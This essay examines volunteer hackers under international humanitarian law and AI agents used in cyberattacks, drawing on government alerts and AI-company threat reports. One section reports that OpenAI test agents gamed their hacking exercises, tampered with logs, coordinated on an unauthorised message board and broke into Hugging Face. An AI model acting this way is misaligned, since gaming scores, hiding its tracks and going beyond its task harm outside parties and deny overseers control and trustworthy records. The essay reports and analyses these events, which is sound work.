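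Google's findings do not establish how the system came to attack French sites. An operator may have chosen them as targets, much as NoName's administrators choose theirs. Or the sites may simply have run software the system could attack, in which case nobody would have chosen them individually, and the operator would have decided only to launch a system that attacked whatever it could.

American agencies have since reported many more attacks but disclosed less about each. On 1 December 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert defines such frameworks as software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack, and names ARTEX and four others. CISA reported responding to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies,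 state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

Four days later, the FBI warned of campaigns around the world since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. Its warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes a wider shift toward "largely automated" attacks. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Some of the attackers could be volunteers acting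 for a state, but nothing in either warning suggests it.

ARTEX is easy to obtain. Its public code repository was taken down on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading and people kept using the tool. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Many of these panels may belong to security researchers rather than attackers.

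### Civilians acting for a side

None of these reports and warnings documents a volunteer who ran an AI agent for one side in an armed conflict.

Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably in the city of Changsha. Two were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

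The group also used agents to find and exploit weaknesses in security products. These agents worked around the clock, and one automated routine found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Separately, thirteen agents gathered publicly available material about foreign militaries and governments on a schedule, without human involvement. The students and their colleagues built these systems, read the results and took over some of the break-ins. They limited this hands-on work to victims inside China, though their automated routines operated worldwide.

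Anthropic calls this espionage and says the material matched a state's intelligence priorities, but it does not report that anyone in government gave the group orders or paid it. The members could have been contractors, would-be recruits building a reputation, or enthusiasts. Anthropic does not connect their work with an armed conflict either. The case is therefore weak evidence about wartime volunteers, but it does show that students can run an operation that would once have looked like the work of an intelligence service.

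A French-speaking hacker who worked alone in the spring of 2026 more closely matches the volunteer's independence. The hacker attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacker got inside at least 14 of them. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then built a service that let anyone search by name for people associated with a political movement.

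Agents did much of the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. Anthropic ranks the campaign among the most autonomous of its cases. The hacker chose the political cause and designed the search service. For a month the whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from paying customers, so the hacker did not pay for the computing. The campaign served no party to an armed conflict, so IHL would not apply to it.

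The remaining claim concerns the war in Ukraine. In October 2026 the Russian security firm F6 said that at least nine "pro-state" hacking groups had used AI tools in targeted attacks on Russian companies that year. *Гибридный заход* (2026), a report on F6's findings by the Russian technology outlet CNews, lists GOFFEE, PhantomCore and Mythic Likho among them. F6 describes "hybrid" operations that people ran with AI as a tool. That is closer to a volunteer who asks a model for help with a script than to one who launches an agent and leaves it to run unattended.

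The term "pro-state" is also broad. It could apply to a military unit, a contractor or a circle of sympathisers, and only the sympathisers would be volunteers in the relevant sense. F6 is a Russian company describing attacks on Russian businesses during a war, so it has good access to the victims but also a reason to link the attackers to foreign governments. Even if F6 is right about all nine groups, its finding does not show that volunteers have handed decisions to AI agents.

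The lack of such cases in these sources is not strong evidence that volunteers have held back. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and volunteers who wanted to avoid notice could run a free model at home or, like the French-speaking hacker, use someone else's access keys. Government warnings rarely name anyone, and a volunteer group could have used agents in a successful attack that investigators described without knowing who was behind it. The documented cases show that one determined civilian has the means, but there is no proof that any has used them for a state at war.

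### Familiar attacks, run faster

Many defenders think the novelty of these operations is easy to exaggerate. CISA says that the new frameworks do not change the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they look for, but let them move faster, try more routes and reach more victims at once. Britain's NCSC titled its own alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". CISA's advice is therefore traditional. It tells organisations to keep software up to date, put fewer systems on the open internet, strengthen logins and divide networks so that one break-in does not open everything. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that the agency regards many of its longstanding recommendations as critical against the new tools.

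Anthropic, whose customers include some of the attackers, largely agrees. It reported in September that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Greater autonomy lowers the cost of an attack and allows more of them, but it does not by itself make each one more harmful.

Although the kinds of attack were familiar, some of the weaknesses that the attackers used were not. The French-speaking hacker usually got in through a previously undocumented flaw in a common website program, and used Claude to develop a way to exploit it. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025, but its count does not show how many of these AI found. Poor results also remain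 common. After fixes for two serious flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI.

Old defences that still work also have to be applied faster. If attackers can get from first contact to privileged access in under three hours, a security team that starts investigating the next morning will be too late to stop them. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automate the first response, such as disabling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and have people review it afterwards. An organisation with good basic security and a quick response should still stop many of these attacks. Small hospitals, town councils and local utilities, which volunteer groups have often attacked, are less likely to have either.

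Agents could change more for volunteer groups than the sceptics' summary suggests. Most of the IT Army's volunteers only ran ready-made DDoS tools. An agent could let one of them break into a system and steal its records or damage it. Defenders already face such attacks, but they would be new to the volunteer, who could then cause lasting harm rather than brief inconvenience. Anthropic similarly argues that because agents reduce the labour an attack requires, targets that were once not worth the effort become attractive.

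### Agents that went beyond their task

In the cases above, the agents broadly did what their operators wanted. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people, although nobody had asked them to. The test used ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which each agent is supposed to break into a prepared program inside its own closed environment. Agents in about 1,200 separate environments began exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and they carried out the break-in together.

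OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, call the incident a coordinated hack lasting several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on all the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their answers would be scored.

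The agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, to get a good score on the task they had been given. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only the programs in the exercises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking the company. An operator's agents can therefore attack a victim she never considered, even when the goal she set was permitted.

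The agents behaved differently under the same instructions. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed to one agent that recognised the operation as "malicious activity" and stayed out of it. Another took part in the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people as well. An operator who has seen one agent behave well therefore cannot be sure that the next one will.

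The readers also criticised the limits on the inquiry. OpenAI restricted it to 7 to 13 July, although the activity had begun earlier and continued later. The researchers spent six days at the company and could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They relied heavily on other OpenAI models to read the records, one of which had played a small part in the incident. OpenAI could also remove material from the report, though the researchers say that, apart from the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report probably left out parts of what happened because of these restrictions, but they give little reason to doubt that the break-in happened, since OpenAI published its own 37-page account of it.

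It is harder to say how often a volunteer's agent would do something similar. These agents were in an unusual position, because their exercises rewarded hacking and, according to one reader citing the report, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into in the intended way. An agent that cannot succeed by permitted means has more reason to look for others. But a volunteer's agent could easily face the same problem. If it were told to disrupt State B's supplies and the freight system's defences blocked it, it might turn to a fuel depot, a port or a hospital that shares a network with the army. The incident shows that this can happen without the operator's knowledge, and a volunteer would be far less able to notice it than OpenAI was.

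## When a volunteer hacker may lawfully be attacked

Lawyers worked out the rules on attacking hackers by thinking about people who do the hacking themselves. State B may attack a hacker in State A's armed forces at any time, even while she is asleep. It may attack a civilian volunteer only while she is directly participating in hostilities, and much of what volunteer hackers have done so far falls short of that.

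### When a hacker counts as a soldier

Each state decides by its own legislation who belongs to its armed forces. Members of US Cyber Command and Israel's Unit 8200 are therefore combatants, and a volunteer would become one if State A enrolled her in its forces.

A group can also qualify without any such law if it is organised and under responsible command, but Rodenhäuser considers this a demanding standard. The members must act as a body, under rules and proper control, in a hierarchy that leads up to the state they fight for. The requirement exists largely so that somebody can make the members obey the law of war.

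Greipl and colleagues are slightly more willing to treat an online group as organised. They accept that its command can be decentralised, and that a digital headquarters, an insignia, a code of conduct or central recruitment could help to show organisation. But the group still needs clear rules and a way to punish members who break them, and it is doubtful whether social sanctions, such as criticism or exclusion from the group, are enough.

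The best-known groups would struggle to meet even this looser version. The IT Army's organisers removed spammers from their chat, and the group accepted the ICRC's eight rules, but neither fact shows that anyone would discipline a volunteer who attacked a hospital. NoName057(16) controls its volunteers' attacks more tightly because its administrators choose every target, but they control the software rather than the volunteers. The group's military ranks are prizes in a game, and a volunteer who dislikes an order can switch the program off.

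### Capture and prosecution

The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to members of the armed forces, including volunteer corps that domestic law has made part of them. It also covers militias and volunteer corps that remain outside the armed forces but "belong to" a state in the war. A group belongs to a state if it fights on the state's behalf and the state accepts this, openly or tacitly. Rodenhäuser thinks a government could show acceptance by hiring a group, or by announcing on social media that the group hacks for it with its approval. Ukraine's public launch of the IT Army came close to such an announcement.

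Belonging to a state is not enough by itself. Members of a militia outside the armed forces become prisoners of war only if the group meets four conditions:

- its commander is responsible for his subordinates;
- its members wear a fixed distinctive sign that others can recognise at a distance;
- they carry their arms openly;
- they conduct their operations in accordance with the laws and customs of war.

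These conditions suit guerrillas in the field better than hackers. A loosely organised group has no responsible command, which also prevents it from forming part of the armed forces. Hackers working from home are unlikely to wear a uniform, and experts disagree about what carrying arms openly would mean when the weapon is a laptop. A group that consistently and deliberately attacks civilian targets also fails the last condition. KillNet, which attacked hospital websites, would have had trouble meeting it even under effective command.

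The Convention offers one more route, the *levée en masse*, in which the people of an unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches. Some scholars have asked whether the IT Army was a digital version of this. *Will the centre hold?* (Mačák 2023), an ICRC legal adviser's study of how digital warfare blurs the line between civilians and combatants, traces the idea to the American and French revolutionary wars and finds virtually no examples in modern conflicts. A *levée en masse* would not include a volunteer who joined from another country, and the idea fits poorly with a group that a minister set up and that has operated for years.

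Prisoner-of-war status matters most when a captured hacker faces prosecution. Suppose a soldier and a civilian volunteer of State A each break into the same military supply database in State B, and both respect IHL. If State B captures the soldier, it may hold him until the war ends but may not try him for the break-in. It may try the volunteer for the same act under its computer crime laws and send her to prison. It must still treat her humanely, under the Fourth Geneva Convention if she meets its criteria and otherwise under basic guarantees that protect everyone. If it is doubtful whether a captured hacker qualifies as a prisoner of war, State B must treat the hacker as one until a competent tribunal decides.

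Enrolling volunteers in the armed forces would give them combatant immunity, but the enemy could then lawfully attack them at any time. In *Crowdsourced War* (2025), an American law review article on civilians who join wars through phones and the internet, Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera examine Ukraine's plan to bring the IT Army into its reserves. They doubt that Ukraine could impose military discipline on volunteers who live abroad or are not citizens. They also expect that an enrolled IT Army could no longer attack civilian targets. But IHL already limits what volunteers may do to civilian targets, so enrolment would mainly change who has to enforce those limits.

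In a war between a state and an armed group, no one has prisoner-of-war status, and either side may prosecute the other's hackers. The ICRC's view is that the state may attack members of the group whose continuing role includes taking a direct part in hostilities. This would cover a full-time military hacker but not an online recruiter or propagandist. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual goes further, and under it a person can count as part of the group simply by participating enough in its activities.

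### Harm to the enemy

Most volunteer hackers are civilians, so State B's right to attack them depends on the ICRC's three-part test for direct participation in hostilities. France and Germany have endorsed the test for cyber operations, and Colombia and Denmark have endorsed it in general. Mačák thinks civilian involvement meets all three parts only in exceptional cases.

The threshold of harm depends on what an act is likely to cause, so a failed attempt can meet it. The threshold is low when the harm is military. A volunteer easily meets it by disrupting an enemy army's communications or logistics, or by wiretapping its high command. The operation does not have to be an "attack" in IHL's technical sense, although a 2021 British statement seems to require one. Defacing a defence ministry's website does not meet the threshold, because it does not reduce the army's ability to fight.

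A volunteer whose act harms only civilians loses her protection from attack only if the act is likely to cause death, injury or destruction. A DDoS attack that blocks a bank's payments for an afternoon causes none of these. Under the ICRC's Guidance, even interrupting electricity, water or food supplies does not meet this test unless it also harms the enemy's military. A volunteer who interrupts these supplies without harming the military may be breaking IHL, but she keeps her protection from attack.

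Whether a DDoS attack reaches the threshold depends on its target. Rodenhäuser gives the example of an attack on a country's air-raid alert system, which could kill people who get no warning of incoming missiles. A volunteer who did this would reach the threshold with the same software that another used against the bank. The *Tallinn Manual* experts considered a DDoS attack on the enemy military's external systems an unambiguous case of direct participation.

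These rules produce an odd result for the volunteer in State A. Disrupting the freight system probably reached the threshold because State B's army depended on it for supplies, even though the disruption may have been lawful if the system was a military objective. Disrupting the hospital's bookings was unlawful, but it did not reach the threshold unless it was likely to kill or injure patients. Rodenhäuser admits that the difference may seem surprising, but explains that the rule is meant to allow force against a civilian only to counter participation of a military kind. State B can still prosecute her for disrupting the hospital's bookings, and it can intern her if it captures her and imperative reasons of security require it.

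That reasoning is sound, because killing the volunteer would be an extreme response to an interrupted booking system. But it leaves the hospital relying on criminal law, which is little help while the volunteer remains in State A, where the police approve of what she did.

Some experts think the bar for military harm is too low for cyber operations. Armies depend on networks, so many digital acts could "adversely affect" them slightly. A volunteer who slowed a barracks' email for ten minutes could arguably reach the threshold. The experts whom Greipl and colleagues consulted asked whether the law needs to be clearer about the type and effect of the acts that count. Raising the bar to the level of an attack, as Britain seems to do, would exclude such minor acts, but it would also protect a volunteer who listens in on the high command, although soldiers may die because of what she hears. Requiring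 a minimum degree of military harm would be better, though states would still have to agree on the minimum.

### Direct causation

The Guidance requires the act to cause the harm in one step. A volunteer who breaks into a factory's control system and wrecks its machinery clearly meets this requirement. But in many operations, one person finds a weakness, another writes the code and a third uses it. Each meets the requirement if their work is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that as a whole reaches the threshold of harm.

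The test for direct participation separates harming the enemy from helping one's own side become able to harm it. Without this distinction, few civilians would keep their protection in a modern war. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols notes that whole populations contribute to wars to some extent, so treating every contribution as direct participation would be too broad.

A volunteer who adds her laptop to a botnet (a network of devices that one operator controls) for unspecified future use has only built up capacity, so she remains protected from attack. If she lends the laptop's computing power to a particular DDoS attack on a military target, she may have become part of that operation. Greipl and colleagues similarly argue that installing a phone app that could support DDoS attacks is not direct participation, whatever the app later does in the background, and that what matters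 is how the person uses it.

NoName's volunteers are close to this line. When the administrators' target list contains only banks and town councils, the volunteers do not reach the threshold of harm. If the administrators added an army's communications server, everyone running the program, including those who had never looked at the list, would be contributing to a specific operation against a military target. The better view is probably that a volunteer who does not know about the military target remains protected, since she did not decide to join that operation. But the enemy would see only her computer attacking its server and could not tell whether she knew.

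Writing general hacking tools for State A resembles making shells in a munitions factory, which the ICRC does not regard as taking a direct part in hostilities. But writing malware to exploit a particular flaw in one enemy system, for an operation State A has planned, can be an integral part of that operation.

The American manual sets a broader test. Acts can count as direct participation in hostilities if, by their nature and purpose, they are "intended to cause actual harm to the enemy." The manual accepts that workers in an ordinary munitions factory far from the fighting are not targets. But it cites an American military lawyer's opinion that the enemy could lawfully have attacked the civilian scientists who built the first atomic bombs. On that reasoning, a talented programmer could become a lawful target because her contribution is important, even if she never takes part in an operation.

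Hathaway and colleagues show that a broad reading might make targets of IT Army volunteers who write tools for others, maintain the group's communications or share information about possible victims. They use the example of an attack on the utility Loesk that cut off power in Russia's Leningrad region, and suggest that everyone from the person who found the weakness to the person who used it might count as a target. In that example, the broad reading and the ICRC's differ less about causation than Hathaway and colleagues imply, because the ICRC also counts people whose work is an integral part of one operation. The two readings differ more about tools written for general use, and about whether a power cut without military effects is the kind of harm required.

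*Will the centre hold?* records that Schmitt criticised the Guidance in 2010 and called its reference to "one causal step" unfortunate. Nils Melzer, who wrote the Guidance for the ICRC, answered Schmitt and three other critics by defending its balance between military necessity and humanity. Wallace, Reeves and Powell later criticised the Guidance too, arguing in 2021 that the American case-by-case approach gives commanders the flexibility that cyber operations require.

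The critics are right that counting causal steps can produce strange results. The ICRC's experts could not agree whether a civilian who assembles a roadside bomb is taking a direct part in hostilities, and there is similar doubt about someone who writes malware before anyone has chosen a target. But a case-by-case approach does not let a programmer know when she may lawfully be attacked. It also leaves the decision to the enemy, who has a strong incentive to decide against her.

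The *Tallinn Manual* experts also disagreed about defence. A minority thought that civilians who maintain ordinary defences on military networks take a direct part in hostilities, because strengthening one side makes the other relatively weaker. Mačák rejects this because munitions workers also strengthen their side without taking a direct part. His argument is persuasive for routine maintenance such as installing updates, but less so for a technician who fights off an enemy intrusion as it happens. Greipl and colleagues warn that employees who defend military networks could lose their protection.

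Mačák also thinks the *Tallinn Manual* goes too far on intelligence. Its experts treated a civilian who uses cyber means to gather information on enemy operations and passes it to their own forces as clearly taking a direct part in hostilities. France and Germany refer more narrowly to tactical information for an attack. Ukraine's ePPO app clearly provides that kind of information. In October 2022 several people in southern Ukraine pointed their phones at a Russian cruise missile and pressed a button. Within seconds air defence crews had its position and path, and they then shot it down. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that these users were taking a direct part in hostilities under any interpretation. A volunteer who copies an enemy ministry's old personnel files is doing something much less closely connected to an attack.

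### Acting for one side against another

An act has a belligerent nexus only if it is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another. A ransom gang that acts only for money therefore takes no direct part in hostilities, even if it stops an army's deliveries.

Civilians who disrupt their own army's communications to protest a war also keep their protection, even if the enemy benefits, because they do not act to support the enemy. This part of the test requires that an act harm one party and be intended to support another. Schmitt has disputed the "and", but if harm to one party were enough, a state could treat its own protesters as fighters, which is a good reason to keep both requirements.

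The enemy cannot know what a hacker intends, so the Guidance's test is how her conduct would reasonably appear in the circumstances. German federal prosecutors took a similar view in 2010 when they closed an investigation into two soldiers, reasoning that a civilian loses protection because she poses an objective military threat, whatever her intent. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, intent is relevant. This disagreement matters more online than on a battlefield. Someone planting a bomb beside a military road leaves little doubt about her purpose, but a flood of network traffic could come from a patriot, a blackmailer or the owner of a hijacked computer who knows nothing about it.

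Attacks on civilian targets are the hardest to classify. Suppose volunteers in State A permanently destroy a State B bank's computers to damage State B's economy. Most of the experts who advised the ICRC thought that violence between civilians counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it specifically supports military operations, and that acting on behalf of a party is not enough by itself. Rodenhäuser thinks the volunteers could meet this requirement if State A used them as part of a larger military campaign. A volunteer who works more closely with the ministry may therefore be easier to attack lawfully than one who acts alone, even if both send the same commands.

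All the experts who spoke on this point at a 2003 ICRC seminar agreed that a civilian who uses proportionate force against an unlawful and imminent attack on herself or her property is not taking a direct part in hostilities. A hospital technician who blocks an intrusion by enemy hackers clearly fits this description.

### For such time as she takes part

In the ICRC's view, a civilian loses protection during the operation itself, preparations closely tied to it, and the journey there and back. A hacker at home makes no journey, so the nearest equivalent period would run from when she begins work on a specific operation until she disconnects, which might be one evening. Learning to program or installing general-purpose tools would not count.

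Schmitt would extend the period in which a civilian may be attacked as far before and after the act as there is a causal connection to it. Hathaway and colleagues describe a programmer who writes malware to disrupt military communications. On the broadest reading, the enemy could lawfully attack her from the first planning meeting, through months of development, until she stopped supporting the finished product.

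The larger dispute concerns people who take part repeatedly. On the ICRC's reading, a volunteer who attacks military networks every Friday night loses her protection on Friday night and regains it when she stops. Critics call this a "revolving door". One of them, Kenneth Watkin, objects that soldiers have to wait for their opponent to reappear before they may shoot. The American manual treats a pattern of participation as continuous, so State B could also attack the volunteer on Tuesday, until she had permanently stopped.

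Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position in 2006. It said that someone who takes part occasionally and then withdraws regains protection, while someone who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them does not. The Friday volunteer might fall on either side, depending on whether a court saw the rest of her week as ordinary life or as a rest between attacks.

The ICRC's reading fits the treaty's words most easily, because protection that a person loses "for such time as" she takes part should return when she stops. A practical flaw in the American reading is that it expects her to show clearly that she has quit. Hathaway and colleagues suggest that a hacker might have to delete her tools, cut ties with the group and even help to undo the damage. The enemy would be unlikely to notice any of this unless she told them, and telling them could reveal who she is.

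Still, the ICRC's reading would make lawful attacks on hackers very rare. State B would have to identify the volunteer, find her and strike, all in the same evening, which it could seldom do. The period when she may be attacked is even harder to define if an operation takes effect later or if software continues it on its own.

Even during that evening, State B must weigh the danger to her family and neighbours and take precautions to spare them. The ICRC asks warring states to consider whether a cyber operation against her equipment would be enough, instead of physical force. Her computer may become a military objective, and destroying it usually removes the threat without killing anyone.

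### When the enemy is not sure

An attacker may know that someone is a civilian but doubt whether she is taking part in hostilities. The rule that people of doubtful status are treated as civilians does not settle what the attacker must do then. Greipl and colleagues say it must presume that she is not taking part, and advise states to give soldiers clear orders for such situations. The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether such a presumption exists. The American manual used to deny that there was a legal presumption of civilian status, but since 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

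The presumption matters most in ordinary encounters. A civilian photographing tanks might be warning her family, collecting evidence of crimes or sending targets to the artillery, and soldiers usually cannot tell which. In the Ukrainian village of Motyzhyn, Russian troops found pictures of their tanks on Hennadiy Merchynskyi's phone and executed him. The pictures alone did not show that he had taken part in hostilities. Even if he had, losing protection from attack never makes it lawful to execute someone in custody.

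At United Nations consultations in September 2020, Vladimir Shin of the Russian foreign ministry said it was "very difficult (if not impossible)" to tell combatants from non-combatants in virtual space. Japan and Brazil have not gone as far. Japan has asked for more discussion of who counts as a combatant there, and Brazil has called direct participation by civilians online one of the main unsettled questions in IHL.

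Shin was right that an internet address does not reveal whether its user is a soldier, but this is a problem of evidence and does not make the legal categories meaningless. If Russia cannot tell whether a Ukrainian hacker is a soldier, the rule on doubtful status, which binds Russia as a party to Additional Protocol I, requires it to treat her as a civilian. Shin's argument would therefore allow fewer strikes on hackers. A government could also use it to argue that the distinction between soldiers and civilians does not work online and need not restrain anyone there, which would be a far more dangerous conclusion.

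### Hackers in countries outside the war

Many volunteers live far from the fighting. If the volunteer lived in State C, which is not a party to the war, her loss of protection under IHL would not be enough to allow a missile strike. Greipl and colleagues point out that State B would also have to respect the strict limits in the United Nations Charter. State B could use force on State C's territory only if State C consented, the Security Council authorised it, or State B was defending itself against an armed attack.

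An "armed attack" under the Charter is different from, and much more serious than, an "attack" under IHL. Disrupting a freight network would be very unlikely to count as an armed attack. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to use force in self-defence when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop an armed attack from its territory. Other states reject that claim, and it would help State B only if the hacking had been grave enough to count as an armed attack.

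State B is therefore realistically limited to the options it would have in peacetime. It can impose sanctions on the volunteer or ask State C to arrest and extradite her. The United States, for example, obtained the extradition of Victoria Dubranova. State B could also disable the volunteer's computer remotely, but that would take effect inside State C, and states disagree about how far international law permits it.

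### Whether to tighten the standards

Mačák is mainly concerned about damage to IHL as a whole. The law protects civilians on the understanding that they generally stay out of the fighting. Digital tools weaken that understanding because anyone with a smartphone can join in from anywhere, and a government can assemble tens of thousands of people within hours. Soldiers who learn that civilians are reporting their positions may begin to treat every civilian with a phone as an enemy. Mačák therefore urges states to involve civilians in cyber hostilities as little as possible.

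Hathaway and colleagues put more of the blame on those who interpret the law. They argue that the broad readings took shape after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the typical civilian fighter planted roadside bombs. Those readings cover far more people when applied to phones and apps. Ukraine placed ePPO and a similar reporting app on Diia, its government services platform, which about 70 per cent of the population have on their phones. On the broadest reading, someone who used Diia to renew a passport and had twice reported a missile could become a lawful target until she proved that she had stopped reporting.

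The authors want the United States and other governments to abandon the broad readings. They also want the ICRC and like-minded states to renew their efforts to tighten the standards for attacking civilians, and they want recruiting states to warn volunteers of the danger.

Their warning about how many people are at risk assumes the broadest answer to every disputed question. They acknowledge that state practice lies between the two extremes they describe, and they do not show that any army has adopted the extreme position towards people who merely have an app. They also call civilian help a godsend for a country in Ukraine's position, which suggests that appeals to keep civilians out will persuade few governments losing ground to a stronger invader.

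Under a stricter standard, volunteers could disrupt an army's communications every week and remain protected between operations, which would give its commanders less reason to respect the rule. The case for tightening the standard is strongest where attacking someone brings the least military benefit, as with people who install software, maintain a chat channel, or took part once and stopped. For volunteers who repeatedly attack military systems, the Israeli court's approach is easier to defend than either extreme.

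States are unlikely to agree on new wording soon. The ICRC tried to produce a consensus text on direct participation but gave up when its experts could not agree. Each government can still narrow its own interpretation, as the United States did in 2023 when it changed its manual's position on doubtful cases.

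## Does launching an AI agent count as direct participation?

A volunteer who breaks into an army's freight system herself takes a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that, under the ICRC's test, she does not take a direct part if she launches an AI agent and leaves it to do the same thing. She would then keep her protection from attack while her agent disrupted the army's supplies. They regard this result as a flaw in the test, which dates from 2009 and is based on the assumption that people make the decisions in an operation.

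Their argument concerns only direct causation. They assume that the operation meets the other two parts of the test because it is likely to harm the enemy's military and is meant to support one side against the other.

### The argument that she keeps her protection

Saito and colleagues compare three volunteers. One, a member of the IT Army of Ukraine, asks a commercial language model to draft a DDoS script, edits it and runs it against Russian military infrastructure from her own computer. Another uses an agent that proposes each step of a break-in and waits for her approval. In both cases a person carries out the harmful act, so the ordinary test for direct participation works.

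The third volunteer gives a team of AI agents the goal of finding and exploiting weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider. She sets some limits, starts the system and leaves. A planning agent divides the work among specialised agents, which spend the next hours or days studying the network, choosing weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and adapting to the defences. The example draws on a research system from 2024, and the authors knew of no volunteer in the war who had used one like it.

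Their argument about the third volunteer has five steps:

1. A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if her act causes the harm in one causal step, or if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
2. The launch does not cause the harm in one step, because the system makes the decisions that produce the harm after the volunteer has left.
3. The integral-part rule links the acts of several people. Here nobody except the volunteer acts, and the test classifies the conduct of human beings, not of AI systems.
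4. The operation is not concrete when she launches it, because nobody has settled which computers the system will attack or how.
5. Her launch therefore counts as indirect participation. It ranks with scientific research, financing and weapons production, and people who do these things keep their protection.

The paper accepts that this classification looks correct on its face, but objects that it defeats the purpose of the test, since the volunteer has aimed an autonomous system at a defined military target. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second and third premises are open to serious doubt.

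### Where a causal step ends

Launching an AI agent can be compared to laying a mine. Someone who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, or when, and may be far away when it explodes. The ICRC nevertheless treats laying it as direct participation, and takes the same view of booby traps, timer-controlled devices and computer network attacks, regardless of delay or distance.

Saito and colleagues answer that the person who lays a mine decides in advance what will set it off, and the mine only carries out that decision. They say the same of a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by rules its author wrote. They accept that chance affects whom a mine hits, but they consider an agent different because it works out what harm to cause, and how, from information it gathers after launch.

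The disagreement is therefore about where a causal step ends. On their reading, it ends when something other than the volunteer makes a new decision. One could also say that it ends only when another person has to act. The ICRC did not define a step, and Schmitt (2010) pointed out that it cannot have meant "one causal step" literally. He wrote that a civilian who gathers tactical intelligence on a battlefield is undeniably taking a direct part, although other people may have to combine, analyse and distribute the information before it affects the fighting.

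The ICRC's examples fit the second reading better. It classes making ammunition in a factory and assembling a roadside bomb in a workshop as indirect participation, and in both cases someone must still fire or plant the weapon. It classes planting the bomb as direct participation, and after that nobody on the bomber's side has to act. Its treatment of voluntary human shields also fits. Civilians who gather around a target to deter an air strike participate only indirectly, because their presence is a legal obstacle rather than a physical one, and the attacking commander must decide whether to call off the strike.

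Once the volunteer launches her agent, no one else has to act before it disrupts the freight system, so the launch is more like planting a bomb than assembling one.

There is also a practical reason to focus on human acts. Protecting munitions workers disadvantages the enemy relatively little, because it can attack the soldiers who use the ammunition. If the agent's decisions protected the volunteer, the enemy could attack nobody, even though she had started an operation against its army. She also resembles a commander, and Schmitt notes that Israel's Supreme Court treated ordering others to take a direct part in hostilities as direct participation. It would be strange for a volunteer to lose her protection for sending ten hackers against the freight system but keep it for sending ten agents.

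Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, reached a similar result for a simpler case. In their example, a civilian releases malicious code that lies dormant until it detects a weakness in the enemy's defences, then paralyses military and civilian systems, including air traffic control. They concluded that using AI to trigger the attack does not break the causal chain, and that such code is only a tool. But the civilian chose the trigger, so Saito and colleagues could class the code with mines and worms.

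Some of the ICRC's language does favour Saito and colleagues. The ICRC says an unbroken chain of events between an act and the harm is not enough to make the act direct participation, and its experts described direct participation as personally taking part in harming the enemy. A volunteer who types two sentences and goes to work does much less than a hacker who spends the night at a keyboard. But a person who sets a timer may do just as little, and the ICRC counts setting the timer as direct participation.

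The better reading is therefore the one based on whether there is a further human act. It explains the existing examples without an exception for mines, and nobody has to decide when a machine has stopped following instructions and started making decisions.

### Operations run by one person

If the launch causes the harm in one step, it need not also be an integral part of a larger operation. The integral-part rule covers people who share the work of one operation. The ICRC's example is a drone strike in which some people fly the aircraft by remote control, others mark the target or relay orders, and a commander oversees them all. The fact that the volunteer worked alone therefore matters only if her launch was too remote from the harm.

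Schmitt would drop the one-step requirement altogether. He argues that the only question should be whether an act is integral to an operation, and that it should not matter whether a group or an individual mounts the operation. Saito and colleagues reject his approach on the ground that it still needs other people to carry out the attack. Their objection misses part of his argument, because he criticises the ICRC for limiting the rule to collective operations. The volunteer's launch would easily qualify under Schmitt's proposal, but that proposal is not part of the ICRC's test.

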